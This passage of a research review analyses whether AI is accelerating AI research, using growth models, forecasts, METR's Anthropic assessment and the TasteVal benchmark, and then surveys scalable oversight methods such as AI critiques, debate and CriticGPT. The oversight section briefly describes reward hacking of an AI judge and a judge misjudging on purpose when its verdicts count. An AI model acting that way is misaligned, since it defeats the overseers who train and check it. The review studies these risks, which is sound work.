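In the second row, making the AI ten times faster, from 20 to 200, raises the speed-up only from 6.9 to 9.6. Halving the human share to 5% while keeping the AI's speed at 20 raises it to 10.3. Going far beyond the ceiling therefore requires giving people less of the work, which means replacing them rather than teaming them with AI.

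Two changes could partly get around this limit. People and AI can work at the same time, but the project still takes the person's 10 hours, so the speedup reaches its ceiling sooner but can't pass it. People can also get faster at their own part, and if they did it in half the time, the ceiling would double. But people improve slowly. In chess, the best player gained rating points about an eighth as fast as the best engine.

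### A bigger workforce gives a step

Amdahl's law gives the speed of one job. To see how the pace of a whole field changes over the years, most takeoff models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how people now apply it to AI. In slightly simpler notation it is

dA/dt = c × L^a × A^p

- A is the level of technology, in this case the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how much it rises per unit of time.
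- L is effective research labour, the work that people and AI do together, counted in human researchers.
- The exponent a measures how much extra researchers help. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Economists usually expect less, because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- The exponent p measures how past progress affects new progress. If p is below 1, ideas get harder to find, and the same researchers achieve a smaller percentage improvement each year.
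- The constant c sets the units.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × L^a × A^(p − 1). With p below 1, the exponent on A is negative, so growth slows as A rises unless L keeps growing.

For example, suppose that a is 1, p is 0, and research labour and software quality both grow at a continuous rate of 20% a year. Then a new AI tool doubles everyone's output overnight, and labour keeps growing at 20% a year from its new level.

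| Years after the doubling | Growth rate of A | A compared with no doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 1.00 times |
| 1 | 33.9% | 1.18 times |
| 5 | 24.5% | 1.63 times |
| 10 | 21.5% | 1.86 times |
| 20 | 20.2% | 1.98 times |

The growth rate doubles at first and then returns to 20%, but the software ends up almost twice as good as it would otherwise have been. In general, doubling L once eventually multiplies A by 2^(a ÷ (1 − p)). A larger one-time uplift would make this gain larger but would not permanently raise the growth rate.

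### When better AI means more researchers

The result changes if L depends on A. Suppose research labour grows in proportion to A^k, so that a 1% improvement in software adds k% to research labour. Putting this into the equation gives an exponent on A of ak + p, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(ak + p − 1). Progress therefore keeps accelerating if ak + p is above 1, and growth slows down if it is below 1.

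In the simplest case, AI does all of the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that needs half the computing power per task lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so k is 1. The condition is then that r is above 1, where r is a ÷ (1 − p). Researchers call r the returns to research effort.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) work through this case with a = 1.40 and p = −0.01, which are averages from three subfields of AI. Each doubling of software quality then makes growth 31% faster, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

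That is a sustained acceleration, and people contribute nothing to it. The AI workforce could also be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that an AI uses about half a million to do a day of a researcher's work. That is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if an AI as good as an expert costs no more to run than today's AIs. Ord points out that the model describes growth in the amount of AI labour, not in its intelligence, and calls the result a "labour explosion".

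The value of 1.40 for a is suspicious because it means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2.6, when economists normally expect less than 2. Chan and colleagues warn that computing power grew alongside the research workforce in the historical data, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from more computers. If a were lowered to 1 to correct for this, with the same p, the sum ak + p would be 0.99, and progress would slow slightly instead of accelerating.

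Other estimates of r are also close to the threshold of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central values from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models. Only the range for language models is entirely above 1.

### Putting people back into the equation

If people must do a share h of the research and nothing can substitute for their work, L can't exceed the human workforce divided by h. With a human share of 1%, 20 million AI researchers would be worth at most 100 times the human workforce. Once L reaches that limit, better software no longer increases it. In effect, k drops to zero and growth starts to slow.

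How strict the limit is depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily AI's work can take the place of people's. At σ = 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions. With a higher σ, more of one can partly make up for less of the other. A laboratory that is short of human judgement might, for instance, have AI run fifty mediocre experiments in place of five well-chosen ones. In Tadepalli's model, when σ is between 0 and 1, even unlimited AI labour can raise research effort to no more than

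human workforce × (1 ÷ h)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

At σ = 0 this is the ceiling in Amdahl's law. With a human share of 10%, the ceiling is 10 times the human workforce at σ = 0, 100 times at σ = 0.5 and about 370 times at Tadepalli's main estimate of σ = 0.61. If σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling, even if the number of people stays fixed.

The next table shows how much progress a fixed human share would allow. It assumes that today's research is unaided human work, the number of researchers stays constant, and AI labour becomes unlimited at once. Research effort jumps to the ceiling, and growth then slows as software improves. The progress columns show how much software improves before its growth rate falls back to today's, measured in years of progress at today's pace. They use Chan and colleagues' favourable values for a and p.

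| Share people must do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Progress | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 0.5 years | 6 times | 1.3 years |
| 10% | 10 times | 1.7 years | 370 times | 4.4 years |
| 1% | 100 times | 3.5 years | 130,000 times | 8.9 years |

Every row in the table shows a one-time gain, but such a gain can come fast enough to look like takeoff while it lasts. With a human share of 10% and σ at 0, the 1.7 years of progress would take about six months. At σ = 0.61, the 4.4 years of progress would take hardly any longer if people were the only bottleneck. But economists have tested this kind of equation only on growth of a few percent a year, so it may not hold at such speeds.

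### Forecasts in which people drop out

In Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centred model, AI gradually takes over tasks as more computing power goes into training it, while people do the rest. This and similar growth models set σ between 0.5 and 0.67, according to Tadepalli. Those values come from studies of how firms in general substitute machinery for labour. Nobody has measured σ for AI research.

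Davidson's later paper with Eth, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), assumes that AI does all of the research, so h is zero and the outcome depends on r. A follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gives about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in under one year. Better software is only one possible loop, since AI could also design better chips and build more of them. Forethought gives odds of about 50% that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

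Explosive growth may require full automation in only one part of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Growth still becomes infinite within six years, because software speeds up research elsewhere and the extra output pays for more research. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literally infinite growth. By the time the model reaches infinity, something outside it must have taken over.

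The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts progress toward full automation. One milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI so good that a company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives a simple way to estimate when it will arrive. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were that AI made coding twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the gain (the uplift minus one) doubled every five months, and that the milestone corresponded to an uplift of 20. Growing from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. By Amdahl's law, an uplift of 20 is possible only if people do at most 5% of the old work. An uplift that keeps growing therefore suggests that people are doing less and less of the job.

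Three months later the group brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They haven't settled on why their model was wrong, so its parameters deserve less trust than its detail suggests.

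A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers. This milestone, like the Automated Coder, compares AI alone with people alone, so a team of both could still outperform either. The group forecasts when AI will no longer need people, which may happen before people stop contributing anything.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) presents a more cautious model. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model, and its assumptions are deliberately conservative. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. Even so, in most of its simulations, research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035.

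### Forecasts in which people remain

Charles Jones thinks people will hold growth back for much longer. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people "must still decide what matrix to invert, what hypothesis to test". He calls such tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Growth accelerates only after AI has taken over the vast majority of them.

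In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build this into a model with σ below 1 and fit it to American data. They find that, on individual tasks, the productivity of machines and software has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. Markus' Academy (2026), summarising a talk by the two economists, reports that this shift accounts for around half of past growth. If so, much of the long-run benefit of machines has come from replacing people at particular tasks.

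Their forecasts, which they label preliminary, are slow by the standards of AI companies. According to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), they forecast that AI will leave output 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion in growth might become visible some time after 2100. In the fastest scenario, according to Bayesian Investor (2026), economic growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30%, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner. He and Jones agree that bottlenecks cap growth but disagree about how long the bottlenecks will last.

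Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, expects people to keep working without slowing growth. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes an AI that can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. The paper separates bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, AI takes over all of the bottleneck work, while people may keep some supplementary work permanently. Output then becomes the sum of a part that grows with computing power and a part that grows with human labour, so a fixed workforce adds a fixed amount to a growing total. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo suggesting that AI may never take over many of today's jobs, because growth doesn't depend on them.

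Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton think the human limit is how slowly organisations change the way they work, however good the technology is. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy "on the timescale of decades" (*AI as Normal Technology*, quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*). AI research could still speed up enormously, because an AI company can use its own models without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt them. This depends on whether advanced AI can come out of an "ivory tower", the question in the subtitle of *Lab vs. Life*. If AI needs experience from real workplaces to keep improving, slow adoption becomes a bottleneck in research too.

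Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust sudden changes of mind. Writing about disappointment with GPT-5 on their site AI as Normal Technology, they ask how reliable people's evidence can be if an update to one product changes their view of where AI is heading. The question also applies to the AI Futures Project's November forecast, because a single METR report influenced it more than anything else did.

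### Does the human share keep shrinking?

These forecasts depend most on their assumption about how far and how fast h falls. Eth and Davidson set h to zero, the AI Futures Project expects it to get close to zero within a year or two, and Jones has it fall over decades. Tadepalli's model is the most useful for testing this assumption, because in it the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

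Progress accelerates in his model if two ratios are both above 1:

- efficiency ratio = growth in AI work per unit of computing power ÷ growth in research effort
- capability ratio = rate at which the human share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth in research effort)

He estimates the first directly, at 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07. For the second, he uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that an AI completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of 96 test tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. He credits a little under half of the growth in the time horizon to better software and the rest to bigger computers, and arrives at a capability ratio of 3.45.

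Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Progress accelerated in 49% of the draws, though he says this figure is not a probability. The efficiency ratio was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. In this model, people are therefore less likely to be the limit than the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of computers can run.

The conclusion about people holds under either of two more pessimistic assumptions, but not under both. If σ is 0, meaning that nothing can make up for missing human work, the capability ratio drops from 3.45 to about 1.35, which is still enough. If instead each doubling of the time horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work, the low end of Tadepalli's range, the ratio is about 1.4. With both assumptions together, it falls below 1, to about 0.54.

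All 200,000 draws assume that a task's length alone decides whether AI can do it. But some short tasks may stay with people however long the time horizon gets. For example, a company's owner might need ten minutes to say what the company wants, and a law might require a human signature. If such tasks make up 1% of research, the human share stops falling at 1% and the acceleration eventually ends. The human share does seem to be falling at present, though this early decline can't show where it will stop. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of the company's research that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% in five months.

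Even if Tadepalli is right, people in the loop would end up doing very little of the work. Each doubling of cumulative research effort cuts the human share by a factor of about 2.5, so five doublings take it from 10% to 0.1%. People would then do about two and a half minutes of work on a project that once took a researcher 40 hours.

### Bottlenecks that are not human

Amdahl's law applies to anything AI can't speed up, not just to people, and research also needs computing power for experiments. In the more pessimistic of the two models in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the elasticity between computing power and research labour is close to zero. A fixed stock of computers would then cap progress just as a fixed human share does at σ = 0. Chan and colleagues note that more efficient software doesn't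 remove this cap. It reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size, but it also lets companies train larger systems in the same proportion, and experiments have to grow with those systems. Tadepalli leaves experiments out of his model, so his 49% applies only if they don't limit progress.

Training also takes time, currently three months or more for the largest runs. Ord calls the time from one AI to its successor the generation time. He shows that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. With a fixed generation time of three months, there are only four generations a year, however much each improves on the last. Growth could still be faster than exponential. If dA/dt equals A × log A, for example, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, but A never becomes infinite. Lifland and his co-authors added training time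 to their model in August, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Companies can avoid part of the wait by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one.

Some experiments also have to happen in sequence because they depend on earlier results. Epoch AI argues that limits on running research in parallel could delay an explosion. Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues expect internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. In mathematics and coding, AI can learn from attempts that a computer checks, but in biology it may have to wait for real experiments.

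METR (2026), introducing a paper that two of its researchers co-wrote, reviews a similar list of bottlenecks and doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It is most uncertain about how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms.

Keeping people in the loop slows AI progress proportionally more as the other steps get faster. If each generation of AI takes 13 weeks to train and people then spend a week reviewing it, a company that skips the review speeds up its cycle by only 8%. If training takes one week, skipping the review doubles the pace.

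## Is AI research speeding up, and are people part of the reason?

Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before late 2025, and AI help is probably the main reason. People still direct the research, but no measurement so far shows how fast the AI would progress without them. The faster pace has lasted only about a year, which is too short to tell whether it is a one-time gain or a lasting acceleration.

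### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had a few staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of two or three full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

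The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
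| Same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. All the figures are for well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work may be slower.

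METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on the missing evidence. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right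 now* (2026), the index scores are public, but the reasons for crediting AI are not. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version.

The doubling comes from comparing a company of people and AI with the same company when its AI was weaker. This is augmentation on a large scale, but it can't show synergy because nobody ran the research without the people.

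### A threshold met on expectations

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of its report expressed less confidence in that conclusion. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2 and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

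In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, but the announcement is therefore partly a forecast. Cotra thinks METR's evidence shows that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

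### A jump, a steeper line, or a late start?

Anthropic's index scores fit more than one explanation. During 2026 the company introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its Opus models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the public models' scores alone could fit a single step up at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. The scores of the unreleased models that METR added to the chart don't fit a single step, because they kept rising faster than the old trend.

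But the data may contain both a jump and a faster pace. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fits quite well. If so, part of the doubling was a one-time gain, and the lasting acceleration is smaller than METR's headline figure.

A third explanation is that Anthropic's models sped up for the same reason OpenAI's had a year earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the blogger still adds to, asks why this shouldn't be the same change a year later. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused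 the 2024 speed-up. Epoch AI also links the earlier acceleration to reasoning models and the changes in training that came with them.

METR partly agrees, since it also thinks causes other than AI help were important in late 2025. It disagrees about what has kept the pace high since then, but its evidence on that is redacted.

### Holding a doubled pace takes more and more help

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. A model's ability depends on both computing power and software, and researchers mainly improve the software. If growth in computing power doesn't speed up, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace.

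Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes that it matters about as much as labour, so that research output rises with the square root of labour. Raising output two to three times then takes four to nine times the labour. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that the uplift is now about ten.

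The growth equation shows why that last point matters. Suppose the index tracks only software quality, software would normally triple every year, and a is 1 and p is 0, as in the earlier example. If AI triples research labour once, progress starts at three times its normal pace but slows to 1.3 times after a year. It averages 1.8 times the normal pace over the first year, close to METR's 1.9, and 1.2 times over the second. One year of data therefore can't rule out a one-time gain.

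To hold the pace at exactly double, AI would have to multiply labour by 2 at the start, 6 after one year and 18 after two. Unless people also get faster at their own part, Amdahl's law allows an 18-fold increase only if they do less than 6% of the original work. So if the doubled pace lasts, people will probably do very little of the research.

Staff surveys seem to support a large uplift. Cotra reports that Anthropic employees informally put their uplift from internal models at about 12x. But the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) also criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". *My picture of the present in AI*, written by an outsider before the Mythos announcement, estimates that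 AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Mythos may have raised the figure a lot, and the two estimates may measure different things, but a rise from 1.6 to 12 within a year would be surprising.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A Korean summary of OpenAI's figures on its researchers' use of agents, *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (2026), reports that the agents do 3.1 times as much labour as people. These figures measure effort, and OpenAI cautions that overall progress probably won't increase as fast.

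### OpenAI's models predict text better

OpenAI has also published a measure of results. A language model's first stage of training, called pretraining, teaches it to predict text. Researchers score the resulting base model by its loss on text it has not seen:

loss = average of −ln(probability that the model gave to the token that came next)

Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) published the company's record and proposed that developers use this measure to set shared safety standards.

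According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models, all tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, each further reduction takes much more computing power than the last, so the decline should have slowed.

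The ratio is so high partly because the first line falls by only about 0.07 from late 2022 to early 2026. That is less than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within months of each other. OpenAI's base models apparently improved very little on this measure for almost three years after GPT-4.

The change in 2026 could therefore be a delayed catch-up. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In this account, OpenAI then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and trained larger models on computing power it already had. This would be a one-time gain that needed little help from AI. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation should have to be more convincing. Pachocki writes in his post that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of fundamental advances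 in pretraining "as soon as 2027", which suggests that he doesn't think it has started.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that the curve doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two indices of general capability, ECI and MCI, don't show the break that OpenAI's loss does. In December, METR researchers hypothesized that this may be because models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

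Even if the acceleration in loss is real and lasting, the record doesn't separate what people contributed from what AI contributed.

### AI can choose experiments too

At OpenAI, people still judge which ideas and results to pursue. Researchers call this ability research taste, and many expected it to remain a human skill for a long time. Jones, for example, listed choosing which hypothesis to test among the weak links that would hold back growth. Taste matters because computing power for experiments is scarce, and someone who reaches the same result with half the chip hours has in effect doubled the company's supply of computers.

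*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests part of this ability on eight open-ended AI research tasks, including choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. A person or an AI acts as the researcher and describes an experiment in words. A separate agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one H100 (a chip for AI work) and reports the results. The researcher then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until the work has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. Every researcher has the same coding agent, so differences in results should come from how they choose and interpret experiments.

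The comparison group was 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The score is

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed ÷ chip hours the AI needed, to reach the same result

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

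The multiplier of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. On that trend, AI caught up with the experts less than four months before Opus 5.5 came out. But the quality of the final results, regardless of the computing power used, has doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no clear change of pace. The experiments therefore show an acceleration only in how quickly AI reaches a good result.

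TasteVal comes closer than the company data to comparing a human-AI team with AI alone. The team is an expert directing a coding agent, and the AI alone is Opus 5.5 directing the same agent. Opus 5.5 did better, so this kind of team had no synergy. But Jaffe and Sherburn did not let the experts use AI to design or interpret experiments, so we don't know how an expert who could discuss each experiment with Opus 5.5 would have done.

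Such an expert might well add something. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another Claude model, rarely repeated a run to check its result. This kind of difference in mistakes makes synergy possible, although changing the AI's instructions could probably also fix the problem.

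TasteVal's tasks are easier than frontier research in some ways. They give a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks that drop could be due to chance. The problem is also fixed in advance, so TasteVal doesn't test whether AI can choose what is worth studying. None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, and neither did any of the experts' submissions, most of which combined known methods.

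Jaffe and Sherburn also put their results into an existing model of when AI progress becomes self-sustaining. If AI runs the whole laboratory, progress becomes self-sustaining for most plausible values of how much it speeds up when researchers improve. If a third of research spending still goes to people, this happens only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. They call these calculations naive extrapolations, but the result matches that of the earlier growth models, in which progress is more likely to sustain itself if people no longer take part in the research.

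### Agents as alignment researchers

In safety research, AI has also come up with better ideas than people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

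Like TasteVal, this is evidence of AI replacing people at a task rather than of a human-AI team outperforming either alone. The result also depends on being able to measure the failures, because an agent can then try many methods and keep what works. AI is weaker without such a measure. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

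These results show that AI can now do some of the work of generating ideas, which people would have to keep doing to stay important to the pace of research. Because the results come from one study at one date, they don't show whether the agents' lead is growing.

### Measurements that would settle it

The simplest test is to keep measuring Anthropic's index. In the calculation above, a one-time tripling of research labour gives an average pace of 1.8 times normal in the first year and 1.2 times in the second. If the index is still rising at about twice its old rate in October 2027, a one-time gain of that kind becomes an unlikely explanation. If the rate has climbed to three or four times the old one, that would be strong evidence of self-reinforcing acceleration. Anthropic would also have to disclose how much computing power it put into pretraining and reinforcement learning, so that others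 could separate the effect of AI help from that of a change in training.

Jaffe and Sherburn could test whether people add anything by repeating TasteVal with each new generation of AI and including experts who choose experiments together with the AI. These experts would need practice, and feedback on the experiments they rejected as well as those they ran. The tasks should also include choosing the problem, with each choice scored by how useful the results are a year later.

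A company could run a similar test on its own research by randomly assigning small projects either to researchers with agents or to agents alone, giving both the same computing power, and recording how many hours people spent on each. If the pace stayed the same as those hours fell, AI would be replacing people. If projects without people fell behind, and the gap did not close as the models improved, people would still be part of the reason for the acceleration. Kaplan writes that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, so the test should use contained projects, and people should review the results before anyone builds on them.

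## Can people still check AI that is better than they are?

AI help usually makes people better at judging AI's work, but in most experiments a person with help judges no better than an AI alone. Google DeepMind found a clear exception in 2025 by giving people only the cases the AI was unsure about. Two broader studies in 2026 did not reliably reproduce the gain. People who judge less accurately than an AI may still be useful as auditors, because spotting a kind of error the AI always misses takes less skill than judging every case better than the AI does.

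### What oversight needs from the person

AI companies train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, training rewards both. Scalable oversight, also called amplified oversight, means using AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided.

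An AI could do all the judging, so a plan that relies on AI-assisted human judges depends on a person with an AI judging better than the AI alone. If the AI alone judges at least as well, the person adds cost and perhaps errors, even if the AI helps them judge better than they would unaided.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, describe what a person could add with two quantities:

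- opportunity = the share of cases in which the person is right and the AI judge is wrong
- risk = the share of cases in which the person is wrong and the AI judge is right

The tests compared Claude Sonnet's answers with the majority answer of three people. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions (the opportunity), and the reverse was true on 15.5% (the risk). Sonnet alone was 65.3% accurate. Someone who always knew which answer was right could raise that to 78.0%, while someone who always chose the people's answer would lower it to 62.5%.

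A judge's average accuracy can be misleading, though, because a model trained on its verdicts tends to learn to exploit its mistakes. If an AI judge is right 98% of the time but always approves one kind of false answer, the model can learn to give that kind of answer much more often. Researchers call this reward hacking. An AI judge might also misjudge on purpose, and then its test scores would be a poor guide to how it judges when its verdicts have real consequences.

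### Three ways to help a judge

With critiques, one AI writes an answer and a second AI lists the answer's flaws, quoting the passage each comment is about. A person reads both, deletes comments that seem wrong, adds any that are missing, and rates the answer. The company then trains the first AI on that rating.

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of an AI defend opposite answers for a fixed number of rounds. Each can attack what the other said in earlier rounds. A judge who knows less than they do reads the transcript and picks an answer. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Experiments usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer and the judge asks it questions. The researchers assign the wrong answer half the time.

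In routing, an AI judges every case and reports its confidence, and a person takes over only when that confidence falls below a threshold. In a variant, the AI splits each case into smaller questions and sends people only the ones it is unsure about.

### AI critics

The first large test, OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), used summaries of short texts. Raters who saw eight AI-written critiques of each summary found 50% more flaws than raters without them. When a person had written the summary to be subtly misleading, critiques raised the share of raters who noticed the planted flaw from 27% to 45%.

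This is augmentation on a task that people can do well alone in about ten minutes. The researchers also found that their models were better at recognising a flawed answer than at explaining what was wrong with it, and the gap was no smaller in larger models. A person who relies on written critiques therefore gets only part of the information the AI could have used to judge the answer.

Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI paid programmers to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. They used this material to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code. CriticGPT caught many more of the hidden bugs than programmers who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each review.

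In OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, programmers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more thorough reviews than programmers working alone, but their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. There was a small synergy, because the programmers removed some of the bugs CriticGPT had invented, leaving the team with fewer of them than CriticGPT for the same thoroughness. A second programmer preferred the team's review to an unassisted person's more than 60% of the time.

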